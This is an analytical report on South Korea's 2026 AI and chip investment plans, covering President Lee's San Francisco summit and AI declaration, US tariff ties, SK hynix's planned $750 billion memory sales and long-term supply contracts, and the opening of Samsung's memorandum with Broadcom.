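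The $880 billion figure is therefore the better guide to what was distinctive about the June plan, while the larger figures are closer to a forecast of two conglomerates' domestic investment. Lee's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, defended the 4,700 trillion won figure shortly before the San Francisco summit. He said it could turn out to be too low, and that the deals companies were about to announce would help people understand it, according to Herald Economy's *이대통령 순방서 대형 AI 계약 예고…김용범 “4700조원 맥락 이해할 숫자 나온다”* (2026). Large chip orders would make the plants easier to justify, but the revenue would also have to cover wages, materials and taxes before paying for any new plant.

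### Company spending and public money

Nearly all the money in these totals would come from companies. The clearest public contribution is the 30 trillion won for chip research, about 2 percent of the government's 1,461 trillion won list. The 20 trillion won for AI in manufacturing combines public and private spending. Lee said the governments of Gwangju and South Jeolla Province could also contribute 5 trillion to 20 trillion won from money tied to the two regions' merger (Moon, 2026, *Lee vows to complete 'Korean-style AI industrial revolution' led by regions*).

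These sums understate the public cost, because the government has also promised power lines, water, roads and tax breaks. On July 2 Lee told officials to give the three megaprojects top priority in the budget and in changes to the law, as Financial News' *Lee* (2026) reports. The government also plans a Future Response Fund, which would save extra tax revenue from the chip boom and invest it in young people, education, the regions and advanced industries, according to *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026) from KDI, a state research institute. Kim Yong-beom expected the fund to exceed several trillion won.

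Samsung can afford its part of the plan as long as the memory boom lasts. Its chip division earned an operating profit of 53.7 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and water lag the fabs*. Its planned chip investment averages about 140 trillion won a year, which is less than it would earn in three such quarters. But the plan runs through 2040, and the boom is unlikely to last that long. In a slump, Samsung and SK hynix would have less to invest. The government would also lose its extra tax revenue, so it might not be able to make up the difference.

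### The top-three goal

Lee's government had set the goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers well before June 2026. The National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), which coordinates AI policy across ministries, adopted the goal as the country's vision at its launch on September 8, 2025. The committee's action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), repeats it. Tsai and Chen report in *South Korean President unveils US$73.6 billion investment to build homegrown AI* that Lee promised 100 trillion won of investment in AI during his 2025 election campaign.

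The action plan's summary presents the top-three goal as a general vision and does not tie it to a particular index. The plan divides the work into 12 areas, including computing infrastructure, AI models, skilled workers and the use of AI in industry. There is no official world ranking, and research organizations that rank countries give different weights to research, investment, computing power and talent, so a country's position can differ by several places between indexes. Because the United States and China are far ahead on most measures, the goal in practice means third place.

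The June plan has narrower goals that are easy to confuse with a top-three place in AI, such as a top-three place in AI robots and the best AI infrastructure in Asia. Some of its targets are measurable, but meeting them all would not show whether South Korea was in the top three in AI. According to the Pusan summary, the government wants to train 100,000 chip workers, buy half of the industry's materials, parts and equipment from Korean suppliers, and raise South Korea from sixth to first in manufacturing productivity.

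SK hynix and Samsung are central to the goal because South Korea already leads in memory. The country's AI models are much less widely used than those of the leading American and Chinese companies, but those companies need Korean memory to run their own models. In San Francisco, Lee pointed to Samsung's leadership in memory and SK hynix's in HBM, and argued that even the best AI model is useless without a steady supply of advanced chips. He wants South Korea to be an "irreplaceable pillar" of the AI supply chain, which would give it influence over AI even if its own models never caught up.

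This strategy is reasonable, but its measure of success differs from that of most rankings. Making memory for other countries' data centers does little to raise a country's position in an index based on AI models, researchers and startups. To rise in such an index, South Korea would need to spend chip profits on computing power that its own developers can use. The data centers are therefore probably more important to the top-three goal than the new chip plants.

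### The dispute over the plant sites

The choice of the southwest drew immediate criticism. About 85 percent of voters in the region had backed Lee in the 2025 presidential election, according to Reuters reporting relayed by 凤凰网, and the opposition questioned whether he was rewarding them. Critics also argued that the government must have forced the two rival companies to invest there, since both had chosen the same region at the same time. The ruling party rejected this.

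In his June 29 speech, Lee said the existing sites around Yongin and Pyeongtaek were nearing the limits of their power and water, while the southwest had plenty of water, renewable energy and cheap land. He denied "twisting companies' arms" and said the government's job was to make investment profitable, not to impose losses. After the main opposition People Power Party accused him of political motives, he wrote on July 4 that he would have announced the plan before the June 3 local elections if he had wanted to improve his approval ratings.

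The last answer explains the timing but not the choice of sites. The argument about power and water is stronger, since a memory plant needs enormous amounts of both and Yongin alone already has several plants to supply. But it shows only that the companies needed a new location, and other regions could have competed for the plants. Lee openly acknowledged a second motive, saying that the southwest had long missed out on development and that the plan served "balanced development" as well as the chip industry.

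Samsung's explanation also does not rule out the critics' view. The company said it was considering Gwangju because it expected government support there with electricity, water, training and living conditions. Lee likewise said that public support should make companies see the region as "far more advantageous". So the southwest may well be the best site for Samsung once the government has paid for the improvements, even though it was not the obvious choice before. This means that politics influenced where the plants would go, though it does not prove that anyone coerced the companies.

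Others doubted that the sites would work. *‘Race against time’* (Park, 2026) identifies two obstacles: workers don't want to leave the Seoul area, and suppliers are scattered across the country. Chipmakers rely on engineers from equipment companies to install and repair machines at short notice, so distance from suppliers can be costly. The government plans to address this by building new cities around the plants, with housing, schools and fast transport links that would put major hubs within an hour's travel. Bizhankook reported mixed reactions even in the regions due to receive the money.

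## The San Francisco summit and President Lee's declaration, July 23 to 25, 2026

Less than four weeks after presenting the three megaprojects, Lee took them to the American companies whose orders they depend on. His office announced on July 22 that he would visit San Francisco before going on to South America. *President Lee, biz leaders to meet Nvidia, OpenAI chiefs in San Francisco* (Ko, 2026) reports that Lee planned to meet four US chief executives one by one, join them at a summit with the heads of four Korean business groups, and watch the companies sign agreements. Some industry executives also hoped the summit would calm investors. Share prices had fallen by double-digit percentages from their highs, partly because of fears that AI spending was about to peak.

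### Kim Yong-beom's preview

On July 23, Lee's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, told foreign reporters that Samsung, SK hynix and Naver would probably announce several long-term contracts at once (이, 2026). He said the amounts would be "very large" but declined to give figures. He called Lee's visit a "catalyst" that had pushed stalled talks between the chipmakers and their American partners toward agreement (Quartz, 2026).

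Kim was more specific about data centers, saying he expected more than half of the first phase's roughly 8 gigawatts to take shape during the visit. A day later he announced 5 gigawatts, about 60 percent of that phase. Accounts differ on whether the sites were settled. Quartz reports that he said the projects would come with named customers, locations and Korean engineering firms, but Herald Economy quotes him as saying that the customers were confirmed and only the land remained to be found.

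He mostly spoke of "contracts", though he said the companies might sign some memorandums in front of the president. Of the two largest chip deals, SK's with Nvidia turned out to be based on letters of intent and Samsung's with Broadcom on a memorandum.

### Lee's meetings with the US executives

The Korean executives reached California before Lee did. On the evening of July 23, SK chairman Chey Tae-won and teams from SK hynix and SK Telecom had dinner with Nvidia's Jensen Huang in Woodside, near the company's headquarters. The heads of Samsung, Hyundai and Naver toured the headquarters the next day, according to Nvidia.

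Lee landed on July 24 and went straight into four meetings at a hotel. He met Dario Amodei of Anthropic first, then Sam Altman of OpenAI, Huang, and Hock Tan of Broadcom, according to Choi (2026) in *President Lee Jae Myung conducts sales diplomacy in the U.S*. Lee made much the same request each time, asking the companies to take a larger part in South Korea's investment plans.

Amodei told him that Korean memory companies had invested heavily in Anthropic and that he planned to work with them on data centers. He also mentioned cooperation with South Korea's science ministry on AI security. Choi quotes Amodei as saying they had already signed memorandums, while The Korea Times' *Lee meets OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs, calls for greater roles* (2026) reports that they were going to sign one.

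Lee asked Altman how a country should distribute wealth in the age of AI. According to Lee's spokesperson, Altman replied that giving the public a share in corporate gains might work better than paying people cash. Lee told Huang that the GPUs Nvidia had promised in October 2025 were arriving smoothly. Tan said that AI competitiveness depended on long-term investment in memory, data centers and talent.

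### On stage at the Midway

The summit took place that evening at the Midway, an event venue in San Francisco's Dogpatch neighborhood. More than 230 people attended, including researchers, startup founders, investors and students, according to *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026). Soh Kim of Stanford University moderated. The table shows who took part in each of the day's main events.

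| Person | Position | Separate meeting with Lee | Summit | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | Yes | On stage | Yes |
| Hock Tan | Chief executive, Broadcom | Yes | On stage | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Yes | On stage | Not on published lists |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Yes | On stage | Not on published lists |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | No | By video | No |
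| Rani Borkar | Head of Azure hardware, Microsoft | No | Not on published lists | Yes |
| Lee Jae-yong | Chairman, Samsung Electronics | No | On stage | Yes |
| Chey Tae-won | Chairman, SK Group | No | On stage | Yes |
| Chung Euisun | Executive chair, Hyundai Motor Group | No | On stage | Yes |
| Lee Hae-jin | Founder and chair, Naver | No | On stage | Yes |

Huang said Nvidia couldn't have invented the supercomputers that now run AI if high-bandwidth memory hadn't been invented in South Korea. Altman said there would have been no AI revolution without Korea, and Amodei said the country contributed "throughout the stack", from chips and infrastructure to talented people.

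Others talked about South Korea as a market. 헤럴드경제's *이재명 대통령 앞 모인 빅테크 거물들 “한국 AI에 투자·협력 확대* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that people should look at South Korea to imagine what will happen elsewhere, because it has adopted AI so quickly. Tan offered to help develop a Korean frontier model, one close to the best in the world. Nadella promised that Microsoft would keep investing in the country's AI infrastructure for years.

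Executives could be expected to say much of this to a host whose country makes scarce parts they need. But Huang's point about memory has substance, because Nvidia's processors would sit idle much of the time without that memory. The praise for Korean AI developers was vaguer.

Chey answered people who thought the Korean companies' investment figures were exaggerated, saying the numbers might be unfamiliar but weren't fanciful. He told the audience that Huang asked him for "more chips" every time they had dinner, and he expected Huang to want more than that day's figure when they next met. Hyundai's Chung wanted cooperation with the American companies to help South Korea's own robotics industry grow, and asked for support for an open system that other Korean developers could use.

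Lee told the audience that the Korean and foreign companies behind the day's announcements had a combined value of more than 20 quadrillion won, or about $14 trillion. That figure is their market value, not their planned spending.

### The dinner, the briefing and the second day

Lee then took a smaller group to the Ramp, a waterfront restaurant, for fish and chips, clam chowder and beer. The meal was modeled on an evening in October 2025 when Huang ate fried chicken in Seoul with the heads of Samsung and Hyundai. According to iNews24's *'깐부 회동' 샌프란시스코서 재현* (2026), Lee said in a toast that they were all "sikgu", a Korean word for family that literally means people who eat together.

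After reporters left, the executives told Lee that South Korea was already one of the world's top three in AI. They urged him to build a Korean model instead of relying only on foreign ones, and thought the country could soon have a top-class one with enough investment. Kim relayed this to reporters without saying which executives had said it. The American guests iNews24 names all worked in AI hardware. The advice may still be good, but it came partly from people who would profit if Lee took it, since Nvidia and Broadcom would be obvious suppliers for a Korean project.

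Kim announced the $950 billion total and the plans for data centers and physical AI at a press center in the city. 헤럴드경제's *靑 “SK 7500억달러·삼성 2000억달러…美 반도체 기업과 9500억달러 협력* (2026) says the companies had decided to "pursue" the $950 billion in chip cooperation, a more cautious word than Kim had used the day before.

At a lunch on July 25, Lee told Korean residents of San Francisco that AI gave South Korea the chance to stop following other countries and start leading, according to The Korea Times' *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity* (2026). He also met venture capital investors. That day, South Korea's National Pension Service signed memorandums on investment cooperation with six venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. Lee was scheduled to leave for Brazil the same day and then visit Chile and Argentina, according to The Korea Times'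 *Lee declares vision to make Korea leader in AI supply chain* (2026).

South Korean critics accused the government of "putting its spoon" on the companies' table, a Korean expression for taking credit for other people's work. Ha Joon-kyung, Lee's senior secretary for economic growth, responded in a radio interview on July 27. He agreed that the companies had led but said the projects were too big for them to carry out individually, according to 최 (2026), in *靑 “美 샌프란시스코 AI 협력, 정부 없이는 불가능”…'숟가락론' 반박*.

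The critics have the better case on memory chips. SK hynix and Nvidia had announced their partnership in June, buyers were already desperate for supply, and Lee himself said at the summit that the companies had worked on their plans for a long time. His visit may well have given them a deadline, which can matter in a negotiation. Ha's argument is stronger for data centers, which can't open without land, permits and a lot of electricity.

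### What Lee promised in the declaration

The San Francisco AI Declaration is a speech that Lee delivered from a podium while the American and Korean executives sat on stage, according to The Korea Herald. It has no signatories, so it does not bind the companies or any other government. For South Korea it is a statement of policy, and carrying out much of it would require legislation, public money or the companies' cooperation.

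The first of Lee's four broad promises was that South Korea would become an "irreplaceable pillar" of the AI supply chain, both as a trusted place to make AI chips and as a hub of other AI infrastructure. The hub would connect data centers, which he called the brains of AI, with the robots and machines that AI controls. Chips would be made in several parts of the country so that production could continue "through any crisis".

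He then promised that South Korea would use AI faster and more effectively than any other country. He said companies would be able to test AI in its working factories, cities and logistics centers. Toward the end of 2026, the government would launch "AI for All", a project to bring AI into public administration, welfare and education for all 50 million citizens.

His third promise was that South Korea would help other countries, including poorer ones, develop AI tools suited to their own languages, cultures and industries. It would also work with international organizations on a project called the Global AI Hub. Lee presented both efforts as an investment as well as aid, since countries that learn to use AI become new markets for it.

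Finally, Lee promised the benefits of AI would reach everyone, including small businesses and vulnerable people. He called the goal an "AI Universal Basic Society", in which AI would help guarantee rights such as education and healthcare. He said South Korea was still working out how to distribute the gains, and that no country had a complete answer yet.

Lee compared AI with the discovery of fire in his closing remarks at the summit, according to 송 (2026), in *'샌프란 AI 선언' 이 대통령 "韓, 대체 불가 AI 공급망 핵심국가로 도약*. Many reports of the speech mention the comparison, but it isn't in the official text. In the same remarks, he made a case to investors that he had left out of the declaration. He argued that businesses need transparent, fair and predictable rules, and that South Korea had proved the strength of its democracy in the turmoil of about two years earlier. He meant the crisis of December 2024,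 when his predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and the National Assembly overturned it within hours.

### How using AI is supposed to improve it

The promise to use AI quickly rests on what Lee called a virtuous cycle. Using AI produces data, developers use the data to improve AI, and better AI makes factories and public services more productive.

Suppose a car-parts factory installs cameras and an AI system to look for cracks. At first the system misses some cracks and rejects some good parts. Inspectors correct it, and the developer trains the system on their corrections, so it makes fewer mistakes and the factory wastes fewer parts. Other factories then have more reason to install it, and they supply corrections of their own.

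Something like this does happen, and South Korea is a good place to try it because it has so many factories and industrial robots. But the cycle can stall. Manufacturers often treat production data as a trade secret, and a developer who can see data from only one factory may end up with a system that works only there. The "data factories" in the June plan are partly an attempt to deal with this problem. New examples also become less useful over time, since the ten-thousandth picture of the same crack improves the system very little.

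It is harder to say who would benefit. Lee invited foreign companies to test their technology in South Korea, but he didn't say who would own the resulting data. If an American company improved its model in Korean factories, it could then sell it to those factories' competitors abroad. The Korean factories would still gain from having it first, but that advantage might not last. The advice Lee heard at dinner is therefore more relevant to this part of the speech than to the part about chips. He didn't promise a Korean frontier model in the declaration.

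Lee also said that even the most advanced chip creates new value only if demand for AI is strong. South Korea can't supply much of that demand itself. Kim had said the day before that American technology companies accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the orders behind the latest expansion plans.

### Which promises can be checked

Few of the promises have a date or number in the speech, so the table adds the targets from the June plan where they apply.

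| Promise | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Trusted base for AI chips | Whether new plants open on schedule, and whether DRAM capacity doubles in five years |
| Hub of AI infrastructure | Data center capacity in operation, against targets of 8.4 and then 18.4 gigawatts |
| Fastest country to use AI | Adoption surveys could help, but Lee didn't choose a measure |
| "AI for All" | Whether it starts around the end of 2026; Lee gave no target for its results |
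| Help for other countries | No budget, list of countries or deadline |
| "AI Universal Basic Society" | No specific benefit, law or deadline |

After Lee, speaking from Brazil, repeated the declaration's main points to his aides, the Korea Times editorial *Korea's ambitious AI vision* (2026) called for a detailed blueprint. One seems necessary, especially for the last two promises. The closest thing to a plan for sharing the gains is the Future Response Fund, which would invest extra tax revenue from the chip boom, but Lee didn't mention it in the speech.

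The promise about chip production also goes further than the government can guarantee. Building plants in the southwest would protect against a power cut or water shortage around Seoul, but would do much less in a war with North Korea or a nationwide shortage of imported fuel. The war with Iran had already significantly disrupted South Korea's energy markets, as Chanlett-Avery and Lee of the Asia Society, a US research and cultural organization, point out.

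Lee also described the new plants as a responsible investment to prevent future chip shortages. But Samsung and SK hynix decide how much to build, and building enough to rule out a shortage could leave them with far too much capacity in a slump.

### AI safety

Lee said very little about AI safety in the speech. He said that South Korea hoped to share its experience of putting "safe, trustworthy AI systems" into practical use, and pointed to its Framework Act on AI. According to the official English text, the country enacted this law "last January". Chanlett-Avery and Lee date the enactment to January 2025, and 송 quotes President Lee in Korean as saying that the law took effect in January 2026, so the English text probably confuses the law's enactment with its taking effect.

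Lee didn't discuss how developers should test powerful models, what they should do if a model proved dangerous, or how to keep AI under human control, and he didn't ask the executives on stage for any commitment on these subjects. At the AI summit that South Korea hosted with Britain in Seoul in May 2024, by contrast, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung and Naver, signed voluntary safety commitments. The 2026 summit was meant to attract investment. The plan from the visit most relevant to safety was Anthropic's cooperation with the science ministry, through which Amodei expected to carry out AI security testing.

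### Tariffs and the $350 billion pledge

The visit came at a delicate point in South Korea's trade relations with the United States, though Lee didn't mention tariffs or the Trump administration in the declaration. In October 2025, two days before Nvidia announced its 260,000 GPUs, the two governments settled the details of a trade deal. The United States would cut its tariff on Korean goods from 25 to 15 percent, and South Korea would invest $350 billion in the United States. The investment would consist of $200 billion in cash, capped at $20 billion a year, and $150 billion for shipbuilding, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul and Washington agree on details of tariff deal* (2025). The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting with President Lee* (2025) lists semiconductors and AI among the fields in which both leaders would welcome Korean investment.

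President Trump later threatened to raise the tariff back to 25 percent and urged South Korea's legislature to write the deal into law. The legislature did so in March 2026 by 226 votes to 8, according to JURIST's *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries* (2026).

The $950 billion is separate from this pledge, under which South Korea invests in the United States. Most of the money in the July agreements would flow the other way, with American companies buying chips from South Korea and some investing there. Samsung's memorandum with Broadcom and the cash part of the pledge are both worth $200 billion, but this is a coincidence.

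The two overlap on where to make memory chips. Earlier in July, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had urged Samsung and SK hynix to make more of them in the United States. Asked about this at his preview, Kim said that the US government had made no formal demand for more chip investment, and that a commerce secretary could be expected to encourage domestic manufacturing.

The San Francisco agreements let American companies secure the memory they needed while most of the new plants went up in South Korea, which gave Seoul another answer to Washington. That answer may not satisfy Washington for long, because the argument for making some chips elsewhere grows stronger as American AI depends more on one small country, even a trustworthy one.

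Kim said that partnerships between big American technology companies and the world's two largest memory makers would strengthen technological and economic ties between South Korea and the United States. On July 25, Lee told the venture capital investors that the two countries should become partners in technology and startups as well as military allies.

Chanlett-Avery and Lee see a second motive. They argue that President Lee wants to keep the alliance strong while depending on it less, because he finds the Trump administration unpredictable, and they place his onward trip to Brazil in that context. They leave open whether business deals can improve cooperation between the two governments, and there was some reason for doubt that same weekend. According to hutchinsong (2026) in *Fault Lines Daily Summary*, a newsletter on Korean affairs, Seoul was formally rejecting complaints from the White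 House and Congress that it had discriminated against Coupang, an American-owned online retailer that does most of its business in South Korea.

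## SK Group's $750 billion in planned chip sales

SK hynix's memory chips would account for $750 billion of the $950 billion, or nearly four-fifths. The planned sales average $150 billion a year over five years. SK hynix's total revenue in 2025 was 97 trillion won, or about $64 billion, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1*, the prospectus for its July 2026 share sale in the United States.

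The plan looks more plausible when compared with SK hynix's 2026 sales, because memory prices have risen so fast. In early July, Fortune (2026) gave a projection of $231 billion for the year. DRAM brings in about 77 percent of the company's revenue, so its DRAM sales would be roughly $178 billion. The planned $150 billion a year is about five-sixths of that. SK hynix could therefore deliver the planned value without making much more memory if prices stayed near their 2026 level and it sold little DRAM outside the plan. If prices halved, it would have to ship twice as much memory under the plan to deliver the same value.

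SK hynix plans to double its wafer capacity by 2030, The American Bazaar reports, though Jensen Huang said in June that this would still fall short of demand for AI. Doubled output could make up for halved prices, but only near the end of the five years.

### The letters of intent with Nvidia

Nvidia is the only buyer for which a sum has been published. In a joint release, Nvidia and SK Group valued their partnership at more than $500 billion, a figure that also covers SK Telecom's planned data center of up to 2 gigawatts. SK hynix would provide Nvidia with a stable, long-term supply of memory, and the two companies would jointly develop new generations of memory, including HBM.

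The companies left out most of the information needed to value the deal. They did not disclose the quantity of memory, the price or a formula for setting it, or whether Nvidia would pay anything in advance. They also did not say how many years the deal covers; the five-year period comes from Kim Yong-beom's briefing.

They also didn't divide the $500 billion between memory and the data center, but the split can be roughly estimated from the government's June data center plan, which would cost about $42 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, SK Telecom's 2 gigawatts would cost about $84 billion, leaving more than $400 billion for memory. Even at $60 billion per gigawatt, memory would make up about three-quarters of the total. SK hynix would then sell at least $76 billion of memory a year to Nvidia alone, more than its entire revenue in 2025.

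Part of this predates July. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and SK Group enter $500 billion AI partnership* counts the June memory agreement as part of the $500 billion. *엔비디아-SK, 2년 LTA 공식화…이젠 삼성전자 차례* (박, 2026) described that agreement as a two-year supply contract, whereas Nvidia called it only a "multiyear" technology partnership. If 박 is right, Nvidia had already promised to buy memory until about mid-2028, and the July letters mainly concern the years after that.

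Kim made the arrangement sound firmer than the companies did. He called the cooperation a kind of long-term purchase contract and said the Korean companies had secured "confirmed" advance orders, according to 송 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 빅테크와 1375조 반도체 동맹…'AI 3대 프로젝트' 가동(종합)*. But SK and Nvidia signed only letters of intent, and neither company mentioned any obligation to buy. Their joint release also includes a notice that nobody should rely on it for "any contract, commitment, or investment decision", though such notices are routine. Kim may have known of terms the companies did not publish.

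TrendForce's *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026) treats the $950 billion more cautiously, as a framework for cooperation rather than guaranteed revenue. Actual sales will depend on how much customers order, the prices they pay, and whether new memory passes their tests and reaches mass production on time.

### Developing HBM with a customer

Joint development matters to a supply deal because a memory maker that joins late may miss a whole generation of processors. Nvidia spends several years designing a processor, and early on it needs to know how much memory will sit beside the processor, how fast the memory will run and how much heat it will give off. SK hynix needs the same information to design the memory stack. It then makes samples, Nvidia tests them with the processor, and the two companies fix whatever fails before mass production starts.

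For this reason, TrendForce notes, large technology companies now negotiate specifications and volumes for several future products at once. Nvidia had reportedly asked all three HBM makers for 16-layer stacks, with delivery as early as late 2026, according to The Next Web. Analysts cited in the same article estimate that SK hynix has 60 to 70 percent of the HBM4 volume for Vera Rubin, Samsung 25 to 30 percent, and Micron the rest. Huang said in June that SK hynix would remain Nvidia's largest memory partner, though it could do so even if it sold less.

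The next step is custom HBM, in which the bottom layer of the stack takes over some of the processor's functions. This makes the two companies more dependent on each other, because Nvidia can't easily replace such a stack and SK hynix can't easily sell it to anyone else. Ordinary server memory follows common standards, so if one customer cancels, the maker can offer the same modules to another, though perhaps at a lower price. A cancelled order for custom HBM could leave SK hynix with finished chips that fit no other product, so it needs firmer commitments to buy as it customizes more.

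### Microsoft and the other possible buyers

SK's Korean announcement, SK Telecom's *SK, 美 실리콘밸리서 글로벌 빅테크와 AI 인프라 협력 확대* (2026), gives a figure of more than $500 billion for Nvidia but doesn't mention $750 billion. Kim (2026), *SK Forms 1,100 Trillion Won AI Memory and Factory Alliance with NVIDIA*, in the business newspaper Edaily, attributes the remaining $250 billion to projects with Microsoft, Anthropic and others. Nobody has published separate figures for Microsoft, Anthropic or the other companies.

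Microsoft's agreement is the clearest of the group. SK hynix would supply its data centers with server memory suited to AI work over the medium to long term. The companies would also look for new memory designs together and test them in working servers, aiming to set a standard for memory in AI servers. The agreement mainly covers memory for central processors, which AI data centers also need in large amounts. The announcement doesn't mention HBM.

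Accounts differ on how far the Microsoft deal had progressed. Edaily reports that the companies signed a supply agreement. SK Telecom says they agreed to "pursue" long-term supply, which suggests they still had terms to negotiate. 서 reports that the science ministry lists the deal as cooperation on memory purchases and gives no value for it. The two companies already had a close relationship. Windows Central's *Microsoft has reportedly scored a massive memory deal with SK Hynix* relayed a report that SK hynix would be the only memory supplier for Maia 200, an AI chip that Microsoft designed for its own data centers.

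Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, discussed data centers with SK and often appears in coverage of SK's deals. The two companies were already building a data center together in Ulsan and talked about expanding to other parts of South Korea. They announced no memory purchase, and AWS isn't on the ministry's list. AWS may well buy SK hynix memory, as most large cloud companies do, but nothing from the summit shows that the $750 billion includes any AWS purchases.

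OpenAI and Anthropic are also possible buyers. SK and OpenAI signed a partnership in October 2025 that included memory supply, and Chey Tae-won met Sam Altman in San Francisco to discuss longer-term cooperation. King (2026) reports in *SK chair says Anthropic asked for supplies to make its own chips* that Chey said on stage that Anthropic had made this request to SK hynix, an ambition he found remarkable for an AI developer. But a request is an early step, and the memorandum Anthropic signed with SK Telecom that day was about data centers.

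| Company | What SK announced or said about memory in July 2026 | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Letters of intent on long-term supply and joint development | More than $500 billion, including a data center |
| Microsoft | Agreement to pursue long-term supply of server memory | None |
| OpenAI | Continuing talks, following a partnership in October 2025 | None |
| Anthropic | A request for supplies for its own chips | None |
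| AWS | Nothing; the talks concerned data centers | None |

The one published sum thus accounts for about two-thirds of the $750 billion, or closer to half without the data center. Other buyers may be missing from the table. Google is one candidate, since SK hynix had reportedly been discussing contract terms with it. *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company had long-term agreements with 14 major customers by late October, so the companies on stage in San Francisco were not its only large customers.

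### Why both sides want a contract for several years

Late delivery of memory chips can cost a buyer far more than a high price. A cloud company may order processors, rent land and arrange electricity years before a data center opens. If the memory arrives six months late, equipment worth billions of dollars sits idle and loses value as newer models come out.

The shortage also looked likely to last long enough to make the promise valuable. TrendForce expected the supply of standard server memory modules to grow by only 15 to 20 percent in 2027, possibly more slowly than shipments of the processors that use them.

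Contracts make it less risky for SK hynix to build plants. It spent 27.5 trillion won on property, plant and equipment in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2023. The company expected its US share sale to raise about $28 billion after costs. In the prospectus, SK hynix says one of the main uncertainties in expanding is whether it will get enough orders to fill its plants, and warns that it may delay or drop announced investments if the market changes.

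Customers could help pay for the plants by paying for chips in advance. SK hynix had reportedly sought advances of at least 10 percent from Microsoft and Google. At that rate, $750 billion of contracts would bring in $75 billion, or three-quarters of the roughly $100 billion cost of the first Yongin plant. None of the companies has said that the July agreements include such payments. If SK hynix has only a letter of intent, its shareholders and lenders would carry nearly all the risk of building the plants.

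A long contract also has drawbacks for the seller. SK hynix already sells much of its output to a small group of customers in the United States and China, and promising them more for five years would increase its dependence on them and leave less for other buyers. TrendForce expects smaller server makers and consumer electronics companies to have more trouble getting memory as the big AI customers reserve capacity. SK hynix warns investors that choosing among customers in a shortage could damage relationships and attract political and regulatory attention.

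### What happens when prices fall

In a similar boom in 2017 and 2018, cloud companies bought memory heavily and prices soared. The companies then bought less while they used up their stocks, just as new production capacity was starting up, and SK hynix's operating profit fell from about 21 trillion won in 2018 to less than 3 trillion in 2019.

The next slump was worse. Demand was strong in 2021 and early 2022, but prices began to drop in the third quarter of 2022. In 2023, SK hynix's revenue was 32.8 trillion won, but the chips it sold cost 33.3 trillion won to make. After research, interest and other expenses, it lost 9.1 trillion won.

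Losses mount quickly when memory prices fall because a plant costs nearly as much to own as when prices are high. SK hynix's depreciation and amortization, the accounting charge for wear and aging of plants and other assets, was about 14 trillion won in both 2023 and 2025. That was 42 percent of its revenue in 2023 and 14 percent in 2025. Cutting production saves little of this cost, so memory makers tend to keep producing in a slump, which pushes prices down further.

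Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told an investor conference in August 2026 that the old long-term agreements were in effect handshakes and could not force customers to buy, according to iNews24's *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (2026). He said Micron's new contracts contain no clause that lets a customer leave early.

A buyer may be tempted to abandon a contract even if it has no exit clause. Suppose a cloud company agrees to buy $10 billion of memory a year for five years at a fixed price. It pays 20 percent of the total, or $10 billion, in advance, and the seller credits this against the last year's deliveries. After two years the market price halves. The buyer still owes $20 billion for the remaining memory but could buy the same chips elsewhere for $15 billion, so it would save $5 billion by abandoning the contract, even though it would lose its advance.

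If the price had fallen by only 30 percent, the same chips would have cost $21 billion elsewhere, and the buyer would have done better to stay in the contract. With a smaller advance of 5 percent, the buyer would owe $27.5 billion, and a price fall of just over 8 percent would make leaving worthwhile. Memory prices have often moved by more than that in a single quarter.

The seller could sue for the rest of the money, so the buyer would have less reason to leave the contract than if this calculation were the whole story. But the seller might not want to sue a customer that accounts for a large share of its sales and is choosing a supplier for its next processor. They would more likely renegotiate, with the buyer getting a lower price in return for a promise to buy more or extend the contract. TrendForce warns that if AI spending disappoints, customers could renegotiate volumes, prices and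 delivery dates.

Sellers can also regret a contract. Memory makers accepted low HBM prices for 2026, but only for that year. The same mistake in a five-year deal at fixed prices would have cost them much more.

A guaranteed minimum can be far below expected sales, as in Micron's long-term contracts. These cover more than half of its revenue, according to *마이크론 "1000억달러 규모 장기 전략 고객 계약 체결* (박, 2026). Analysts expected Micron to sell about $130 billion of chips in its 2026 fiscal year, so half would be $65 billion a year, or around $300 billion over the life of the contracts if sales held steady. Micron can enforce a minimum of $100 billion, about a third of that.

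SK's $750 billion is seven and a half times Micron's guaranteed minimum, although SK hynix's projected 2026 sales were less than twice Micron's. The Korean figure probably counts everything the companies hope to trade, at roughly current prices. If SK hynix signs contracts like Micron's and can enforce a similar share, its guaranteed revenue would be closer to $250 billion, which is still four times its 2025 revenue.

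Much depends on when the shortage ends. TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to keep rising into the second half of 2027, though more slowly. An analyst named Yu, quoted in Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s record US IPO tests the AI trade’s hottest corner*, thinks the first Yongin plant alone will raise SK hynix's capacity by about 60 percent by 2030. He says that this plant and new ones from Samsung, Micron and Chinese companies will probably weaken memory makers' power over prices and could cause a slump.

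Both forecasts could be right, since memory could be scarce through 2027 and oversupplied by the end of the decade. SK hynix would then get its best prices early and depend most on its customers' commitments to buy in the later years. If the June supply contract lasts only two years, Nvidia has so far signed nothing firmer than a letter of intent for those later years.

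## Samsung's $200 billion memorandum with Broadcom

The remaining $200 billion of the chip total comes from a single memorandum of understanding (MOU) between Samsung and Broadcom. Most of the money would probably go to Samsung's memory business, although it was the head of Samsung's foundry, Han Jin-man, who was photographed with Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, after the signing in San Francisco.

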